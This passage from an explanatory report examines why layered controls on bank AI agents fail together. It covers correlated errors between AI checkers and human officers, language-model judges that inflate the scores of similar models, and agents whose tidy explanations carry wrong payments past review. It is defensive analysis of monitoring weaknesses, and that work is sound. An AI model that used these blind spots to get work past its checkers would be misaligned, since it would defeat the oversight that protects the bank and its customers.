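Old disputes may not resemble current ones, so the bank could also use what the FDA calls shadow deployment. The new version would work on live disputes for two weeks without its decisions reaching customers or staff, and the bank would see where those decisions differ from the old version's. Shadow deployment can't fully test an agent whose next step depends on its last action, because the shadow version can't email a merchant and wait for the reply.

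Before relying on staff to stop a bad update, a bank should test them in a realistic drill. The supervisor would get the customer complaints, false alarms and full queue that a real failure would bring, and the bank would time how long the supervisor took to press the kill switch. If that took 20 minutes and the agent could do serious harm in five, the bank would need an automatic stop.

Banks and regulators would have to cooperate on an incident reporting scheme. NASA's experience suggests that a body with no power to punish should run it, perhaps a university or an industry association. Staff could report agents' errors and near misses to this body, which would remove names and publish warnings. Regulators could promise not to penalise a bank for an unintentional error that it reported within, say, ten days. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate misconduct, and the bank would still have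 to repay customers who lost money.

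## What happens when several layers share the same weakness?

Engineers who multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That assumption proved wrong at Fukushima, where a single flood disabled several safeguards. In a bank, the failure can be much less visible, as when an AI checker and a human reviewer both approve the same wrong payment because it looks convincing. Experiments on software, language models and forecasting have repeatedly found that separate checkers make mistakes together more often than chance would predict. Buying the checkers from different companies helps, but less than one might expect.

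### The beta factor

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as the combination of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that lets the cause reach several components. For example, the cause might be a maintenance manual that gives the wrong setting for a pressure sensor. If one technician uses the manual to set both of a plant's sensors, the shared manual and technician are the coupling mechanism.

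Engineers often estimate the danger with the beta factor, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. If the beta factor is 10%, a tenth of each pump's failures also disable the other pump, and the chance of losing both is

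0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

That is about 11 times as high as before. A third identical pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too, leaving the chance of losing all three at about 0.001.

Nuclear engineers can estimate beta factors from a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory maintain. Banks have no equivalent database for AI agents and their checkers, so a bank that wants a beta factor has to measure it itself.

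### The same two checkers, three times the losses

Suppose a bank's agents propose 1,000 wrong payments over several months. An AI checker and a human officer both examine every one. The checker misses 10% of them and the officer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the number that pass both is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20

Now suppose that 50 of the wrong payments look right to both, perhaps because the agent matched a charge to the wrong merchant and wrote a tidy explanation. Each checker's overall miss rate stays the same, so the AI checker misses 50 of the other 950 payments and the officer misses 150 of them. If those remaining misses are independent, the total that pass is

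50 + 950 × (50 / 950) × (150 / 950) ≈ 58

| | Independent misses | 50 payments fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the AI checker | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the officer | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 20 | 58 |
| Share of the AI checker's misses that the officer catches | 80% | 42% |

The first two rows are the same in both cases, so a bank that tested each checker separately would not see the problem. The beta factor fits this example poorly because it assumes identical components, while the 50 cases that both checkers miss are half of the AI checker's misses but only a quarter of the officer's.

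The correlation between the two sets of misses is easier to use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study from Capital One and Columbia University, give the standard formula for the share that both checkers miss:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The 58 payments correspond to a correlation of about 0.32. At the worst possible correlation, the officer would catch nothing that the AI checker had missed, and 100 payments would pass. The bank can't work out from the two miss rates alone how many payments, between 0 and 100, would pass.

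### Twenty-seven programs with the same faults

Some software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption behind it. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later wrote *Engineering a Safer World*.)

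Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not communicate with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than expected if the programs had failed independently. The same team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometry.

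Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected to inaccurate statements about their work and said they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. Programs can fail together more often than they would by chance and still be more reliable as a group than alone.

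Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found both effects. They gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same mistake. When they needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

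Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't fix a mistake that two of the three members share. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting among AI-written programs delivered less than half the gain expected if their failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model.

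### How often language models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be more alike.

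One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A bank that used one as an agent and the other as a checker would have had almost no independent check, even though the models came from different suppliers.

Studies from 2026 have found similar patterns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts that into the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

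9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators were more independent, with scores between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison probably favours people somewhat, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Checking models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Some shared errors may also come from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions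 that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong, and found some where the models agreed with one another because the question itself was flawed.

Two studies are closer to work that banks do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In calm markets, when all three gave an opinion, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together provided about as much information as one. Such a high correlation follows almost automatically from the unanimity, because models that all recommend buying a stock are all right or all wrong. The sample is also small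 and mostly technology stocks. Even so, a trader who treated the three matching answers as three separate pieces of evidence would have been badly overconfident.

Shared errors also inflate scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and each judge gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied a related bias, in which a model scores its own summaries above those written by people or other models, even though human raters see no difference in quality.

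None of these studies measured payment errors, and their correlations range from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so a bank can't apply one of those figures directly to its own controls. Their results still make independence between layers a poor starting assumption.

### One vendor, one summary and a few models

Suppose a small bank buys its refund agent, an AI checker and a fraud model from one vendor. The agent and the checker run on the same language model, and all three use the same merchant data feed. If the feed gives two merchants the same code, the agent matches the charge to the wrong one, the checker confirms the match, and the fraud model gives the wrong business a low risk score. The one bad record therefore gets past all three controls.

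The checker may also miss more errors at the bank than its advertised miss rate suggests. The vendor might report that it misses 10% of errors in a general test. At the bank, though, the checker has to catch the payments that the agent got wrong, and those are the cases most likely to confuse a second copy of the same model. The bank should therefore measure the miss rate on its own agent's mistakes.

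An officer who reads only the agent's summary depends just as heavily on the agent, and automation bias strengthens that dependence if the officer can also see that the AI checker has approved the payment. This is how a bank could end up with the 50 payments in the earlier calculation that wrongly pass both checks.

The component that many banks share may be the model itself. Kurshan and colleagues note that financial firms depend heavily on a limited set of outside models, and the Financial Stability Board included supply-chain and concentration risks in its draft practice on suppliers. A bank can list its own suppliers, but it may not know which model a supplier's product uses or what its competitors have bought.

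Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which people applied to many firms and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that is reasonable, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere, but a model's mistake about a good applicant would also be repeated across firms. Borrowers could face the same problem with lenders. Zhang cites research finding that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch.

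### 200 components that all pass

The credit example from de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, in which people with short credit histories lose some loans because of a penalty for uncertainty, also shows how many checks can share one weakness. They simulated 200 credit components that assessed two equally creditworthy groups. The estimates were about twice as uncertain for the group with short histories.

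All the components also responded to a shared signal about losses on the bank's loans and raised their penalties as the simulation ran. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps. The local checks recorded no violations because they looked only at scores after the penalty, a limitation that two hundred such checks share with one.

They then added a monitor that compared approval rates across the whole population. When the gap passed 5 points, the system reduced the authority of the most penalising tenth of the components and corrected the rest. The gap stayed at 5.2 points.

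A counterexample in the paper proves that passing every local check doesn't guarantee a fair overall result. But the size of the simulated effect is weak evidence about real lending, because the components were simple formulas, not language models, and the simulation's settings pushed the penalties upwards, so the gap between groups was bound to widen. Monitoring was also easier than it would be at a real bank, because the monitor had the exact gap without delay, whereas a bank might have incomplete data on which group an applicant belongs to. The paper doesn't estimate how much the corrections would cost in bad loans or refused business.

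### What the remedies buy, and what they cost

Evidence is mixed on whether the obvious remedy, using a different model in each layer, helps. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another method it was slightly higher. The models' accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation between their errors.

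The payment example shows why. These illustrative changes all start from the 58 payments that passed both checkers:

| Change | Wrong payments that pass both |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| A different AI checker, equally accurate, with a correlation 0.1 lower | 46 |
| A better AI checker that misses 5%, with the same correlation | 38 |
| The officer sees original records, so only 10 payments still fool both automatically | 24 |

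A bank could easily end up worse off if it chose a weaker checker only because it came from another company. Chen found that mixing models helps when they are of similar quality and fail on different questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats different vendor names as weak evidence of independence, since vendors' models often learn from overlapping data, and recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update. A second supplier also requires another contract, security review and set of validation tests.

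Combining different checkers also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of two AI checkers wrongly objects to 2% of 1,980 correct refunds a day, and either objection sends the case to an officer. If the checkers object to the same refunds, officers get about 40 unnecessary cases a day. If they object independently, officers get about 78. At three minutes each, the extra cases add nearly two hours of work a day.

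How the bank combines its checkers' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Instead of taking a majority vote, the bank can hold a payment when any checker objects and let a person decide, as long as it can handle the extra reviews.

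Simple deterministic rules are often a better source of independence. A rule that allows one refund per transaction works no matter how persuasive the agent's explanation is, and it costs little to run. But rules catch only the problems someone anticipated, and they can still rely on data from the agent. A rule that compares the refund with the merchant's returns policy will apply the wrong policy if the agent gives it the wrong merchant name. If the bank's own refund policy is wrong, every checker that follows it will approve the same wrong payments.

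Separate data helps with the cases that fool every layer. In the last row of the table, the officer sees the card network's record and the merchant's delivery confirmation. These expose the mismatch in 40 of the 50 deceptive payments, and the officer misses about 16% of those 40, which is the ordinary rate. Checking outside records slows the review and may add a fee for each lookup, so the bank might buy them only for large or unusual refunds. It should also check that the second source is separate, because two data companies may resell the same file.

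De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest a dependency graph, a map of which agents and controls share models, data or tools. The bank can use the map to decide where to look for shared weaknesses, then test what it finds with fault injection, which they also propose. For example, staff enter a wrong merchant code in a test system and see which controls still catch the error. If the code defeats three controls that the map shows as separate, the map is missing a connection.

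A bank can test the officer and the AI checker together by planting errors. The most useful result is the share of the checker's missed errors that the officer catches. In the payment example, that share is 80% if their misses are independent and 42% if they are correlated. If the bank planted 200 wrong payments, it should expect about four to pass both checkers with independent misses and about 12 with correlated ones. The test takes up officers' time, and its weakness is that staff tend to plant the mistakes they already know about, so some of the errors should come from real losses and successful customer appeals.

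Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The bank asks two models whether a refund is owed, then separately asks them whether the same refund is not owed. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made an error, whether or not the refund is owed. The test takes little enough computation to run on live cases. It can't detect when two models consistently give the same wrong answer, so a clean result is only weakly reassuring.

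### Why use AI checkers at all?

Without an AI checker, there is often no check at all. If the refund agent gets 1% of its disputes wrong, it makes 20 errors a day, and officers who check 20 small refunds a day at random will find an error about every five days.

Suppose the bank adds an AI checker that shares many of the agent's weaknesses and misses 40% of its errors. The checker would still catch 12 errors a day. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions, officers would get about 32 cases a day, which two of them could split and finish in under an hour. More than a third of those cases would be real errors, and people are better at finding errors when errors aren't rare. Reviewing flagged cases would use the officers' time far better than random sampling does, but the bank should keep a small random sample to find out what the checker misses.

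This checker would fail the chemical industry's test for an independent protection layer, so the bank should not count it as one. It is still worth having for the 12 errors it catches. But if the bank raised the $200 ceiling because of the checker's approval, the eight errors a day that it misses could become much more expensive.
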